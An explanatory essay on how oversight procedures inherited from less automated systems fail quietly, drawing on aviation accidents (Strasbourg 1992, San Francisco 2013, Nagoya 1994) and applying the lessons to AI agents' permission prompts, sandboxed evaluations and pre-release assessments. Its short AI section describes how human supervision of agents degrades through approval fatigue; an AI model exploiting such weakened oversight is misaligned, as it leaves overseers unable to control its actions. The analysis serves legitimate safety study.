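# When old oversight procedures are extended to more autonomous systems: lessons from automated cockpits for AI agents

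## How cockpits and AI agents are supervised

Airline pilots, plant operators and people who use AI systems supervise their machines largely through procedures that set out who checks what, when, and what to do if something looks wrong. When a more autonomous machine arrives, the organisation usually keeps the existing procedures, perhaps with a line or two changed. A *carried-over procedure* is a check, rule or drill designed for a less autonomous system and kept for a more autonomous one. A crew can perform such a procedure exactly as written and still miss a hazard that the new machine introduced.

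*On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures* (Degani and Wiener, 1994), a study for NASA of three major US airlines, describes a problem with the traditional rule for setting altitude. Under that rule, the pilot who is not flying dials in the altitude the aircraft should climb or descend to. But once the autopilot is on, this setting helps control the flight path, because the autopilot will not cross that altitude. A crew that keeps to the old rule therefore splits control of the flight path between two people, and little in the cockpit would alert them to this, since the same pilot turns the same knob as before. Several fleets noticed the problem and gave the job to the pilot flying whenever the autopilot is engaged.

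### The older cockpit and its checks

An airline crew divides its work between two roles. The *pilot flying* controls the aircraft's path. The *pilot monitoring* watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out any departure from the intended path, and steps in if necessary. These definitions come from *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), non-binding advice to airlines from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". In an earlier edition, *AC 120-71A* (2003), the FAA preferred the new term because the old one "misses the point", since studies of crews and accidents had shown how much depends on monitoring.

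Both pilots scan the instruments and check, for instance, that the aircraft's speed and climb match what its nose angle and engine power should produce. Most of the airlines that Degani and Wiener knew of also required a spoken callout 1,000 feet before the aircraft reached its target altitude. If an approach drifts too high, the monitoring pilot says so and the flying pilot answers "correcting". If two such challenges in a row get no response, the monitoring pilot in the FAA's example announces that he or she has control and breaks off the landing.

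For most normal tasks, a pilot first sets the switches from memory, in a fixed sweep across the panel. One pilot then reads out a short checklist of the most important items while the other looks at each and states its position. A checklist therefore mainly catches slips in something a person has just done, and is much less useful for catching a setting that a machine changes by itself ten minutes later.

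Cockpit supervision has two last resorts, manual override and the emergency drill. In a manual override, a pilot disconnects or overrules the automatic system and flies by hand. The FAA still counts on this. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) makes each pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually, and treats the pilot flying as in control whether the autopilot is on or off. In an emergency drill, the crew may do the first steps from memory and the rest from a written list. The FAA's 2017 advice is to avoid memory steps where possible and otherwise to keep them to fewer than three, with no decisions partway through. That makes sense for frightened people in a hurry, but it depends heavily on the crew recognising which emergency they have.

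### What the automation took over

Autopilots are older than the jet airliner. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, summarizes their history in *Operational Implications of Automation in Advanced Technology Flight Decks* (1992). The first autopilots used gyroscopes to hold the aircraft steady. By the late 1950s they could follow radio beams, and automatic landings and the autothrottle, which sets engine power, followed in the 1960s.

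From the 1980s, a flight management computer held the route and calculated the path and speed for each part of it, and the autopilot and autothrottle could follow its instructions for much of the flight. The autopilot moves the elevators, the tail surfaces that tilt the nose up or down, while the autothrottle moves the thrust levers. Either can hold the airspeed. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry safety body, explains that the autopilot controls speed by tilting the nose when the autothrottle holds a fixed thrust, and the autothrottle controls speed when the autopilot is holding an altitude or a rate of descent. Which arrangement applies depends on the *mode*, the setting that determines an automatic system's goal and how it responds to a given input.

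ICAO described the crew of an automated aircraft as "more peripheral" to its operation. Pilots who had once worked the controls directly now gave the aircraft instructions through keyboards and selector panels. ICAO stated that the benefits of automation far outweighed the problems, and the FAA also found improved safety when it reviewed automated cockpits in 1996. But ICAO also thought that automation could remove small errors while making larger ones possible, and that it had reduced the crew's manual work more than their mental work.

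Many cockpit procedures survived automation partly because no single change looked big enough to justify starting again. According to ICAO, airlines and manufacturers added each new device to the cockpit when it was ready, without an overall plan for how people and automation should share the work. *Human Oriented Procedure Design*, a paper on how airlines write procedures, describes operators likewise revising old procedures bit by bit to suit new aircraft. Small revisions usually work well, but over the years the accumulated changes can make procedures unwieldy or even dangerous.

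Degani and Wiener found one airline whose first policy for its automated aircraft was to fly them as much as possible like a Boeing 727, a jet from the 1960s. At other airlines, two-pilot crews made engine-start callouts that had apparently come from three-pilot aircraft, where a flight engineer read out gauges that the pilots could not easily see. In the newer cockpit, both pilots had the gauges in front of them. These callouts seem harmless, though they add a little noise. There is also a reasonable argument for carrying procedures over on purpose. One manufacturer that Degani and Wiener visited kept its new procedures close to those of its previous model so that pilots' habits would transfer. Whether an old check is worth keeping depends on whether it still serves its purpose, which its age alone doesn't show.

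### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects the people left to supervise it. It is mostly about process industries, such as chemical production, but includes some examples from cockpits.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks. In practice, the operator monitors the automatic system and takes over when it goes wrong.

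Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. A former expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a novice again, and will struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own handling. He also takes over only when something has already gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

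Taking over from an automated system also requires knowledge, which fades without use, as manual skill does. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

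Bainbridge thought monitoring was worse, although it sounds easier. Laboratory work going back to Norman Mackworth in 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers sometimes tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a written log of the readings. Bainbridge replied that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, so operators could complete the whole log without making anyone safer.

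Companies install computers to make certain decisions because the computers make them better and faster than a person. The person supervising the computer therefore cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to approve them. Bainbridge called this kind of supervision "an impossible task".

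Her last point bears most directly on carried-over procedures. An automatic controller corrects for small disturbances, which can "camouflage" a developing fault because the readings stay normal until the fault exceeds what the controller can correct. She concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The opposite is a *quiet failure*, which can happen to procedures as well as machines. A procedure fails quietly when it stops protecting against a hazard but still appears to work.

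Bainbridge's argument rests on other people's experiments and doesn't measure how often automated systems fail. Some of those experiments point the other way. In one, people controlled a simple task better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complicated cockpit simulator. The half-hour limit applies to watching something that hardly changes, and pilots have other tasks. Still, the core of the argument has held up well enough for the FAA to repeat it. In 2017 the agency warned airlines that pilots are often unaware that their own monitoring has slipped, and that lapses occur in quiet periods as well as busy ones. Automation can make flying safer overall and still leave the problem that Bainbridge is best read as describing, which is that trouble will be concentrated in the rare cases when people who are out of practice have to take over. She concluded that the most reliable systems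 may need the most spending on operator training.

### AI agents and their controls

An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug. The agent then reads the files, edits some of them, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail, without a person choosing each step.

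Developers and users rely on three main controls. The first is the *permission prompt*, in which a running agent stops and asks a person to approve one proposed action before carrying it out. The second is testing in a closed environment. The developer runs an *evaluation*, a test of what the model can do or how it tends to behave, on computers that are supposed to have no connection to real systems, so that the model can attempt a break-in, for example, without hurting anyone. The third is a safety assessment, in which the developer weighs the test results and other evidence to decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

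Each of these procedures depends on a condition that must continue to hold. Approval helps only if the person reads and understands the request. The closed test needs an environment that is actually closed, and the pre-release assessment needs tests that resemble what the model will do after release.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument directly to agents. They point out that a reviewer of an older AI system judged a single output, such as a risk score, whereas an agent produces a long stream of plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can properly review them. In their view, testing beforehand cannot make up for this, because developers build agents to be flexible and so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. Testing many-step behaviour is also expensive. The user therefore has to supervise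 the agent in real time while trying to do some other job, and tends to stop paying close attention after enough prompts.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" in a position paper whose evidence is uneven. The most relevant evidence is that experienced programmers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Much of the rest comes from studies of chatbots and essay writing, or from people describing their own lapses. One objection is that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while they are under way. That seems right, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

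### Four questions for each case

The crew of the Space Shuttle *Endeavour* were trying to deploy a satellite they had rescued, but neither the main circuit nor the backup sent power to the cradle that held it. Degani and Wiener recount that engineers had wired *Endeavour* differently from NASA's other three orbiters, but nobody had changed the checklists on board or in Mission Control to reflect the difference.

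Four questions take such a case apart:

- **What did the procedure assume?** That all the orbiters had the same wiring.
- **What changed?** The circuits on the new one.
- **What went unchecked?** Whether the listed steps would still power the cradle.
- **What could have revealed it?** Probably a comparison of the checklist with the new wiring before launch.

*Endeavour*'s crew were at least lucky that the failure was obvious. The satellite stayed where it was, and engineers on the ground helped find a workaround.

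The crew in that case followed the checklist. In a pilot's report that Degani and Wiener reprint, the crew broke a sound rule. On an approach to San Francisco, the first officer selected a descent mode that leaves the engines idling, with a target altitude close to the ground. The airline's procedures explicitly forbade this. The captain, who had been looking down to change a radio frequency, looked up to find the aircraft too low and losing speed, and had the first officer change the mode. The remedy for this kind of failure is training, discipline, or a design that makes the mistake harder to make, but stricter discipline does not help when a crew follows a rule that is no longer adequate.

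Accident statistics tend to blur the difference between pilots who don't follow procedures and procedures that don't suit the operation. In a study of 93 accidents that destroyed jet airliners between 1977 and 1984, the leading crew-related cause, at 33 per cent, was "pilot deviation from basic operational procedures". Degani and Wiener thought this label somewhat misleading because it doesn't address whether the procedure suited the operation. They had watched a first officer on a 50-minute flight use the checklist only once, after engine start. He was formally at fault, but the checklist included many items only to match the airline's long-haul jets.

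The fourth question is the hardest to answer fairly. The answer usually depends on a *precursor*, an incident or error that did little harm but shows how a serious accident could happen, such as the San Francisco approach. After an accident, precursors look like obvious warnings, but at the time each was one of a great many reports of small problems that had turned out fine. So it matters who had the report, and whether they had any reason to connect it with the procedure that later failed.

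## Knowing which mode the autopilot is in: Strasbourg 1992 and San Francisco 2013

Pilots scan their instruments for anything that doesn't fit what the aircraft is supposed to be doing. In an older cockpit they normally knew what that was, because one of them was moving the controls or had just set a simple autopilot to hold a height or heading. Airlines kept the scan and its spoken callouts for aircraft in which one knob could command different things depending on the mode. The scan is much less likely to catch a *mode error*, an action that would be right in the mode the pilot believes is active but is wrong in the actual one, because the pilot thinks the job is done and looks elsewhere. Researchers call it an *automation surprise* when an automatic system does something its crew did not expect and cannot readily explain. The San Francisco crew were surprised too late to prevent the crash,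 and the Strasbourg crew may never have noticed that anything was wrong.

### The descent into Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 belonging to the French domestic airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while descending towards Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. Eighty-seven of the 96 people on board died. According to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft was airworthy and its autopilot stayed on until at least the last second before impact.

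The crew had prepared for an approach on which a radio beam would guide the aircraft down. Three departing aircraft would have delayed them, so they switched late to an approach based on a beacon that gave direction and distance but no descent path, which meant the pilots had to set the descent themselves. In his briefing, the captain took the 5.5 per cent slope from the chart and correctly converted it to an angle of 3.3 degrees.

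A pilot could set the A320 autopilot's descent as an angle in degrees, in flight path angle mode, or as a rate in feet per minute, in vertical speed mode. Both modes used the same knob and display window. The window left off the last two digits of a rate, so 3.3 degrees appeared as 3.3 and 3,300 feet per minute appeared as 33. Letters about a third the size of the digits identified the mode, and the button for changing it was some distance from the knob.

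An aircraft's rate of descent is its ground speed multiplied by the tangent of its descent angle. The investigators put the ground speed at about 170 knots, or roughly 17,200 feet per minute.

- At an angle of 3.3 degrees, the aircraft would have lost 17,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 990 feet per minute.
- At a rate of 3,300 feet per minute, its path sloped down at arctan (3,300 ÷ 17,200) ≈ 11 degrees.

The Ministry's figure for the intended descent is 800 feet per minute, which is based on the slower speed of a normal final approach. By either figure, the aircraft descended three to four times as fast as the captain intended. It began its final descent from about 5,000 feet, at the right distance from the beacon, and hit the mountain 58 seconds later on a descent path of about 11 degrees.

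The flight recorder did not store the autopilot's mode, so the investigators inferred it from the aircraft's motion. The autopilot starts to ease off as the aircraft nears the selected descent rate, which makes a small jolt in the recording. In these conditions, the jolt would come 1,050 feet per minute short of the target. It came at about 2,250 feet per minute, which fits a target of 3,300. In angle mode, even the steepest possible setting, 9.9 degrees, would have produced an earlier jolt and a final rate of only about 3,050. Vertical speed mode was therefore almost certainly active.

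The investigators were less sure how 33 had got into the window, and thought two explanations "quite probable". The captain may have believed he was in angle mode, because he had forgotten to press the button or had pressed an identical one nearby that showed altitude in metres. Or he may have known he was in vertical speed mode and dialled in the digits he remembered from his briefing without thinking about the units. The investigators also considered a careless flick of the knob, since one full turn adds 3,200 feet per minute, but the captain would have had to stop on exactly 33 by chance. They thought a fault in the panel was very improbable but could not exclude it. Eight months later, another panel passed wrong values to an autopilot, the only such fault known in 1.4 million hours of A320 flying.

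Mode error is therefore a probable but unproven explanation of the Strasbourg crash. If the captain instead mixed up the units, he knew which mode he was in, and that affects what could have prevented his mistake.

### What the crew did not notice

Air Inter required the monitoring pilot to call out every mode change shown on the flight mode annunciator, a strip along the top of each pilot's main display. In the last part of the flight, the co-pilot called out none of the six mode changes. The pilots should also have checked their height against their distance when they were nine nautical miles from the beacon. They were already about 550 feet too low at that point, and the cockpit recording contains no sign that they made the check. Because the crew did not carry out the procedure they had inherited, Strasbourg is only partly an example of a procedure that failed even though people followed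 it.

Some of the omissions are understandable, because radar guidance had left the aircraft to one side of the approach line and the pilots were turning, extending flaps and starting down at nearly the same time. When the captain began the descent, the co-pilot was busy with the flaps the captain had just asked for. But the pilots had also omitted callouts in quieter parts of the flight. They barely talked to each other, and they had flown the A320 for only 162 and 61 hours.

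If the co-pilot had made every callout, hearing "vertical speed" might well have stopped a captain who thought he was in angle mode. It would not have revealed the error if the captain knew the mode but had dialled in the wrong number. Air Inter required no callout of the selected rate or angle, and the main display did not show it, even though Airbus taught pilots to confirm their selections there. The inherited procedure therefore had a gap, because pilots could check the setting only in the window where the wrong number looked right.

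The instruments showed the steep descent. The vertical speed needle reached the end of its scale at 2,000 feet per minute, and the indicator was amber for about the last 40 seconds. But the flight director's crossed bars, which guide a pilot onto the selected path, were centred, as they would be on a normal approach, because the autopilot was following its setting accurately. The captain noticed the rising airspeed 28 seconds before impact and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why it was rising. Twelve seconds later he said quietly, "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend", though the investigators could not tell whether he meant the aircraft.

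Pilots had made this kind of error before the accident, but nobody seems to have connected the cases. It happened fairly often in A320 training, where the pilots or their instructors usually caught it quickly. From incidents in airline service, the Ministry of Transport and Tourism estimated that such an error went unnoticed for some time about once in 100,000 flight hours. That would imply about 14 cases in the hours the fleet had flown by the end of 1992. In two reported incidents, a ground-proximity alarm alerted the crew to the wrong mode. Some reports reached the investigators only after the accident, so Airbus and Air Inter may not have known the whole pattern.

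Observers recorded 81 crew errors on 50 A320 certification flights, and none of the errors involved a misunderstanding of modes. This offers limited reassurance, because the surviving records do not show for certain which modes those crews used.

### The autothrottle at San Francisco

Asiana Airlines Flight 214 approached San Francisco on 6 July 2013 in daylight and good visibility. The Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of its 291 passengers died. In *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident to a few actions in the last two minutes of the flight.

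The captain, Lee Kang Kuk, was still learning to fly the 777 and had an instructor beside him. The aircraft was too high. To come down faster, Lee selected flight level change mode, in which the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude the crew has set. The crew had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing and climb. The aircraft was already below that, so the autopilot began to climb.

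Lee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot put them and does not control airspeed. He then lowered the nose. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD.

Lee said he had thought the automatic throttles were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crash landing at San Francisco International*. He had some reason to think so, because in other modes the 777's autothrottle could add power by itself if the airspeed fell too low, but in HOLD it could not. A pilot who believes the autothrottle will prevent low airspeed has less reason to keep checking the airspeed indicator, which was the main protection left in HOLD.

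At 500 feet, where crews typically judge whether an approach is under control, the airspeed was 137 knots, exactly on target. But it was falling fast, the engines were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when about 700 would have been right. The Flight Safety Foundation described the favourable indications at this point as deceptive. A pilot who checked only the airspeed would have judged the approach acceptable. The crew noticed the low speed and low path at about 200 feet, but did not try to climb until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

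The NTSB put the crew's handling and monitoring first among the causes. It also listed the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not explained well enough. That seems about right, because airspeed is among the most basic things a pilot monitors, and a crew flying by the older rules should have caught the loss of speed without knowing anything about HOLD. But others had anticipated Lee's misunderstanding. An FAA test pilot had questioned the design during flight tests of the Boeing 787, whose autothrottle behaved the same way, and Boeing had added a note to the 787's manual. This warning was much clearer than the one before Strasbourg, since the manufacturer and the regulator both knew of it before the accident.

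### Experiments on monitoring

We can't tell from two accidents whether these crews were unusual. In a study published in 1994, Nadine Sarter and David Woods put 20 experienced Boeing 737-300 pilots through a simulated flight designed to test their knowledge of the flight management computer. The pilots handled routine tasks well. Most of their difficulties came from losing track of the active mode or not fully understanding how the system worked, especially in unusual situations when time was short. In a later simulator study with 18 A320 pilots, Sarter and Woods found that the typical error was changing from taking a wrong action to failing to act, because pilots missed automatic actions they had not expected.

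In a 2007 study, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots as they flew a one-hour scenario with several difficult automation events in a full simulator. The researchers also tested the pilots' understanding of the automation. The pilots looked at basic flight readings, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode indications. They often failed to confirm modes they had selected themselves or to notice changes the automation had made. Sometimes they looked at the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's path.

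That last result suggests that making pilots look at the annunciator more often may not solve the problem. The study shows how monitoring breaks down, but its scenario was deliberately hard, so it doesn't measure how often this happens on an ordinary flight. It also provides little evidence about two pilots checking each other. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, collected eye-tracking data from Boeing 737 crews partly because there was very little research on the monitoring pilot, even though regulators were calling for better monitoring.

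In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked more generally whether reliable automation makes people worse at catching its failures. Their volunteers, who were not pilots, did three computer tasks at once. They kept a moving target centred, managed fuel, and watched engine gauges that an automatic system normally corrected. When the system occasionally missed a fault, the volunteer was supposed to step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

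People caught about 33 per cent of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82 per cent when its reliability varied. In a second experiment, people whose only job was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them, so the faults were not simply hard to see. It seems that people with other work to do stop checking a system once its behaviour becomes predictable.

This only partly fits the two cockpits. The laboratory system failed far more often than an airliner's autopilot does, and pilots have training that the volunteers lacked. More importantly, the automation at San Francisco, and probably at Strasbourg, was working as designed, but in a mode or with a number that the pilot had not intended. The experiment helps explain why a busy crew would leave the vertical path or the airspeed to the machine, but not why they misunderstood what the machine was doing.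 The simulator studies are better evidence on that question.

### Whether more callouts would help

Mode callouts are the easiest remedy to adopt. One pilot reads the new mode aloud from the annunciator, and the other compares it with what he expected. After the San Francisco crash, the NTSB issued 27 recommendations. One of the four addressed to Asiana was to reinforce the callouts for changes to the autopilot's settings. This made sense because the airline's crew had changed modes without telling each other.

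The Ministry of Transport and Tourism was more cautious after Strasbourg, where the airline already had a strict rule. It found signs that pilots became laxer over time about the callouts they had learned in training, and that other airlines had the same problem. Some airlines wanted pilots to call out every mode change and others only abnormal ones, and the investigators thought every policy had disadvantages. They recommended studying why pilots omit callouts rather than simply requiring more of them.

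This caution is reasonable because mode changes tend to come in clusters, when the monitoring pilot is also setting flaps and talking to air traffic control. A rule that requires more talking will be hardest to follow when it matters most. Pilots can also recite a mode without thinking about it, as Bainbridge's plant operators could write down readings without noticing them.

At San Francisco, a callout of "HOLD" would have helped only if one of the pilots knew that HOLD meant no speed protection. Lee evidently did not, but the instructor might have, which is a fair argument for making the call anyway. Callouts help pilots catch a mode they haven't noticed, but are much less useful when a pilot has noticed the mode and misunderstood it.

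### Displays and alarms

A clearer display can prevent an error that a callout can at best catch. For the A320, the Ministry recommended showing the rate in the window in a form that nobody could mistake for an angle, and repeating the selected value on the main display. It also wanted newer aircraft in general to show the vertical path better. The A320's navigation screen showed a detailed map of the route from above but no side view of the descent or the ground beneath it, and both pilots at Strasbourg had been absorbed in the sideways error that the map showed clearly. Airbus has since changed the autopilot interface, as Flight International reported. Writing the rate as a full-length number would have made it easier to spot either of the captain's likely mistakes at Strasbourg, confusing the modes or confusing the units.

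The same fix does not work for HOLD, because the word was already on the display and legible. In 2021 Mumaw proposed an "interpreter display" to address this. Today's annunciator shows abbreviated mode names, and pilots have to remember what each one implies. An interpreter display would show the implication, for instance that nothing is controlling the airspeed. Mumaw presented this as a second-best plan, since simpler automation would be better but manufacturers are unlikely to redesign aircraft already flying. The idea addresses the 2007 study's finding that pilots can look at a mode and not grasp its consequences. It would still need testing in busy cockpits, where pilots might not read another line of text.

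A ground-proximity warning, by contrast, measures the height above the ground and sounds an alarm whatever mode the crew believe the autopilot is in. In the five years before 1975, the United States averaged 2.8 accidents a year in which a crew flew a controllable airliner into the ground or water. The country then made the device compulsory, and from 1979 to 1989 there were three such accidents in total. The Ministry credited the alarm with part of that improvement.

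Air Inter's A320 was wired for the device but did not have one installed. The airline had tried early versions in the 1970s and rejected them because of false alarms, and French rules did not require one. On 16 December 1991, five weeks before the accident, the French civil aviation authority wrote to Air Inter to express surprise at this and ask what it planned to do. The airline had not replied by the time of the crash.

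In a simulation of the flight, the alarm sounded 18 seconds before impact. Crews take five or six seconds to react, and the autopilot would have needed about seven more to stop the descent, leaving roughly five to spare. But the investigators declined to say that the alarm would have saved the aircraft, because the model available when Air Inter made its choice gave false alarms on this approach. They thought a crew used to dismissing those would almost certainly have dismissed the real one too. Approval fatigue among people who supervise AI agents is a closely related problem. A crew trained to climb at every alarm, on an approach redesigned to avoid false ones, would very probably have reacted in time. Air Inter fitted the device to its whole fleet during 1992, and France made it compulsory the following January.

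A terrain alarm is less useful to a crew about to land, as at San Francisco, because the aircraft is supposed to be near the ground. Flight 214 had a low-speed warning, but it sounded only about ten seconds before impact. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to develop requirements for an alert based on height and engine power as well as speed, so that a crew low on approach with idle engines would hear it sooner. The pilots would still have to take control from the automation correctly, which a crew at Nagoya in 1994 failed to do when they pushed against an autopilot that was set to climb.

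## Overpowering the autopilot by hand: Nagoya 1994

A pilot who disagrees with the autopilot can overrule it by pushing or pulling hard on the control column. Airbus called this override a safety device, which regulators required so that a crew could regain control from a faulty autopilot. Pilots who rely on it assume that a hard enough push gives them sole control of pitch, the angle of the aircraft's nose relative to the horizon. This was untrue on the Airbus A300-600 in go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons a landing and climbs. The manual told pilots not to work against an autopilot that was working properly, so the form of oversight carried over here was a habit, and the equipment that allowed it, rather than a written airline drill.

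### The last hundred seconds of Flight 140

On the evening of 26 April 1994, a China Airlines A300-600R from Taipei was approaching Nagoya in good visibility, with the first officer flying by hand. It stalled and crashed beside the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account, lists an accidental hand movement as the first in the chain of causes.

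At about 1,070 feet the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which selects go-around mode. The lever sits under the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as fingers closing around the knob. Engine power rose, and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed within seconds. He told the first officer to disengage something, probably the go-around mode, and then to push the nose down to regain the path.

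Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots, perhaps for help in getting back to the path. Neither pilot mentioned it, and the investigators could not establish who had done it. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots commanded a climb while the first officer went on pushing for a descent. The flight recorder shows what happened to the tail and the nose:

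| Seconds after the slip | Event | Tailplane, nose-up | Elevators, nose-down | Nose above horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Autopilots on | 5.3° | 3.5° | 5° |
| 32 | Tailplane reaches its limit | 12.3° | 8.5° | 4° |
| 44 | First officer switches autopilots off | 12.3° | 9.9° | 6° |
| 58 | Captain takes over | 12.3° | 14.1° | 11° |
| 66 | Captain gives up the landing and adds power | 12.3° | 14.1° | 22° |
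| 80 | Stall warning | 8.1° | 11.7° | 52° |

The captain pointed out twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but the crew never left that mode. They had probably pressed the button for landing mode, which does nothing in go-around mode until the pilot has selected other modes. After switching the autopilots off, the first officer reported, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The captain took the controls and pushed the column fully forward, but the nose kept rising. The aircraft stalled, reached about 1,730 feet and fell.

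### Why the two inputs built up

The tailplane is the small horizontal wing at the back of the aircraft, and the elevators are hinged to its rear edge. On the A300 the whole tailplane can also pivot. Crews and autopilots use this slower movement, called trim, to hold a steady pitch without constant force on the column.

The A300-600's autopilot moved both the elevators and the tailplane. When a pilot pushed the control column forward with about 20 kilograms of force, a mechanical limiter disconnected the autopilot's motor from the elevators, but the autopilot still controlled the tailplane. Go-around mode required a climb and the aircraft wasn't climbing, so the automatic trim kept turning the tailplane nose-up, moving it seven degrees in about 18 seconds. The first officer needed more and more elevator to hold the nose down.

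For a while, the pilot's elevator input and the autopilot's tailplane input cancelled each other's effect on the flight path. The aircraft flew level and then, with less engine power, started down towards the runway, so the override seemed to be working. But the deflection of both surfaces kept growing, and a pilot can counter the tailplane only while there is elevator travel left. The tailplane and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, and a degree of tailplane movement has considerably more effect than a degree of elevator movement.

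Switching off the autopilots stopped the tailplane but did not move it back. The aircraft's balance also depended on low engine power, because the A300's engines hang below its wings and extra thrust raises the nose. At about 570 feet, the aircraft was slow and nose-high enough to trigger an automatic protection against stalling, which applied maximum power. This would help an aircraft in normal trim, but here it pitched the nose up further. The captain then decided to climb away, which added power again.

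Airbus originally designed the A300-600 with a warning sound, the "whooler", for tailplane movement in both manual and automatic flight. The British regulator complained that it sounded too much during automatic landings, so Airbus turned it off whenever the autopilot was flying. This left the pilots, in a dark cockpit, with a position indicator and a pair of turning wheels beside their seats to show that the tailplane was moving.

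### When a push disconnected the autopilot

In Airbus's original A300-600 design, no amount of force on the control column would disconnect the autopilot in pitch. Two later changes made it disconnect at about 15 kilograms of force, but only in some conditions.

| Autopilot mode | Original design | After the 1988 change | After the 1993 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most modes | Stays on | Disconnects | Disconnects |
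| Go-around, above 400 feet | Stays on | Stays on | Disconnects |
| Go-around or final landing phase, below 400 feet | Stays on | Stays on | Stays on |

Flight 140 had the 1988 version. In nearly every mode other than go-around, a firm push on the control column would have switched the autopilot off, so a pilot who was mistaken about whether the aircraft was in go-around mode would also be mistaken about what the column would do. The trim switches on the control wheel were similarly inconsistent. According to the FAA, pressing them disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but in landing and go-around modes it neither disconnected the autopilot nor moved the tailplane. The first officer apparently pressed his switches three times while the autopilots were on.

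The captain had flown Boeing 747s, and the Commission thought he might have expected to override the A300's autopilot as he could the 747's. In a letter to the FAA four months after the accident, the NTSB (1994) explained that pilots could disconnect Boeing and Douglas autopilots at any height and in any mode, for example by applying force to the control column or using the trim switch. The A300-600 also let pilots help the autopilot with light pressure while it was joining the descent path, which a crew could easily have taken as permission to push at other times.

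We don't know whether the captain was relying on any of this. In comments printed with the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's report, France's accident investigators said the first officer had most probably engaged the autopilots without telling the captain. If so, the captain believed he was coaching a colleague who was flying by hand, and "push it down" was an ordinary instruction.

### Three earlier incidents

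Crews had already put three Airbus aircraft into this condition and recovered:

- **March 1985, an A300-600.** The crew evidently thought the autopilot was off and pushed the aircraft below the altitude it was holding. The tailplane went to its nose-up limit, and when the crew added power the nose rose to 24 degrees. The captain recovered with manual trim, which also disconnected the autopilot.
- **January 1989, an older A300 at Helsinki.** The captain accidentally triggered the go levers and pushed against the climb to spare the passengers discomfort. The nose reached 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots before the crew recovered, using the trim wheel.
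- **February 1991, an A310 at Moscow.** After a controller ordered a go-around, the crew pushed to soften the climb. The nose reached 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled and climbed repeatedly, getting as high as 11,755 feet.

Airbus's 1988 change covered the mode involved in the 1985 incident but not go-around, the mode in which the next two incidents occurred. The Moscow incident also shows why the timing of disconnection matters. As the aircraft climbed through about 1,500 feet, the autopilot switched to the mode that levels off at a selected altitude, and the crew's push now disconnected it. By then the tailplane was 12 degrees nose-up, and the crew still believed the autopilot was on.

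These precursors were unusually similar to the Nagoya accident. Helsinki had the same accidental trigger, and in June 1991 Airbus sent operators a bulletin describing the rest of the sequence, in which a pilot pushes the control column forward during a go-around, the elevators and tailplane move in opposite directions, and the aircraft pitches up and loses speed.

### The modification notice

On 24 June 1993 Airbus issued a service bulletin offering airlines new software for the two flight control computers on each A300-600. With this software, 15 kilograms of force would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "Recommended", one step below "Mandatory".

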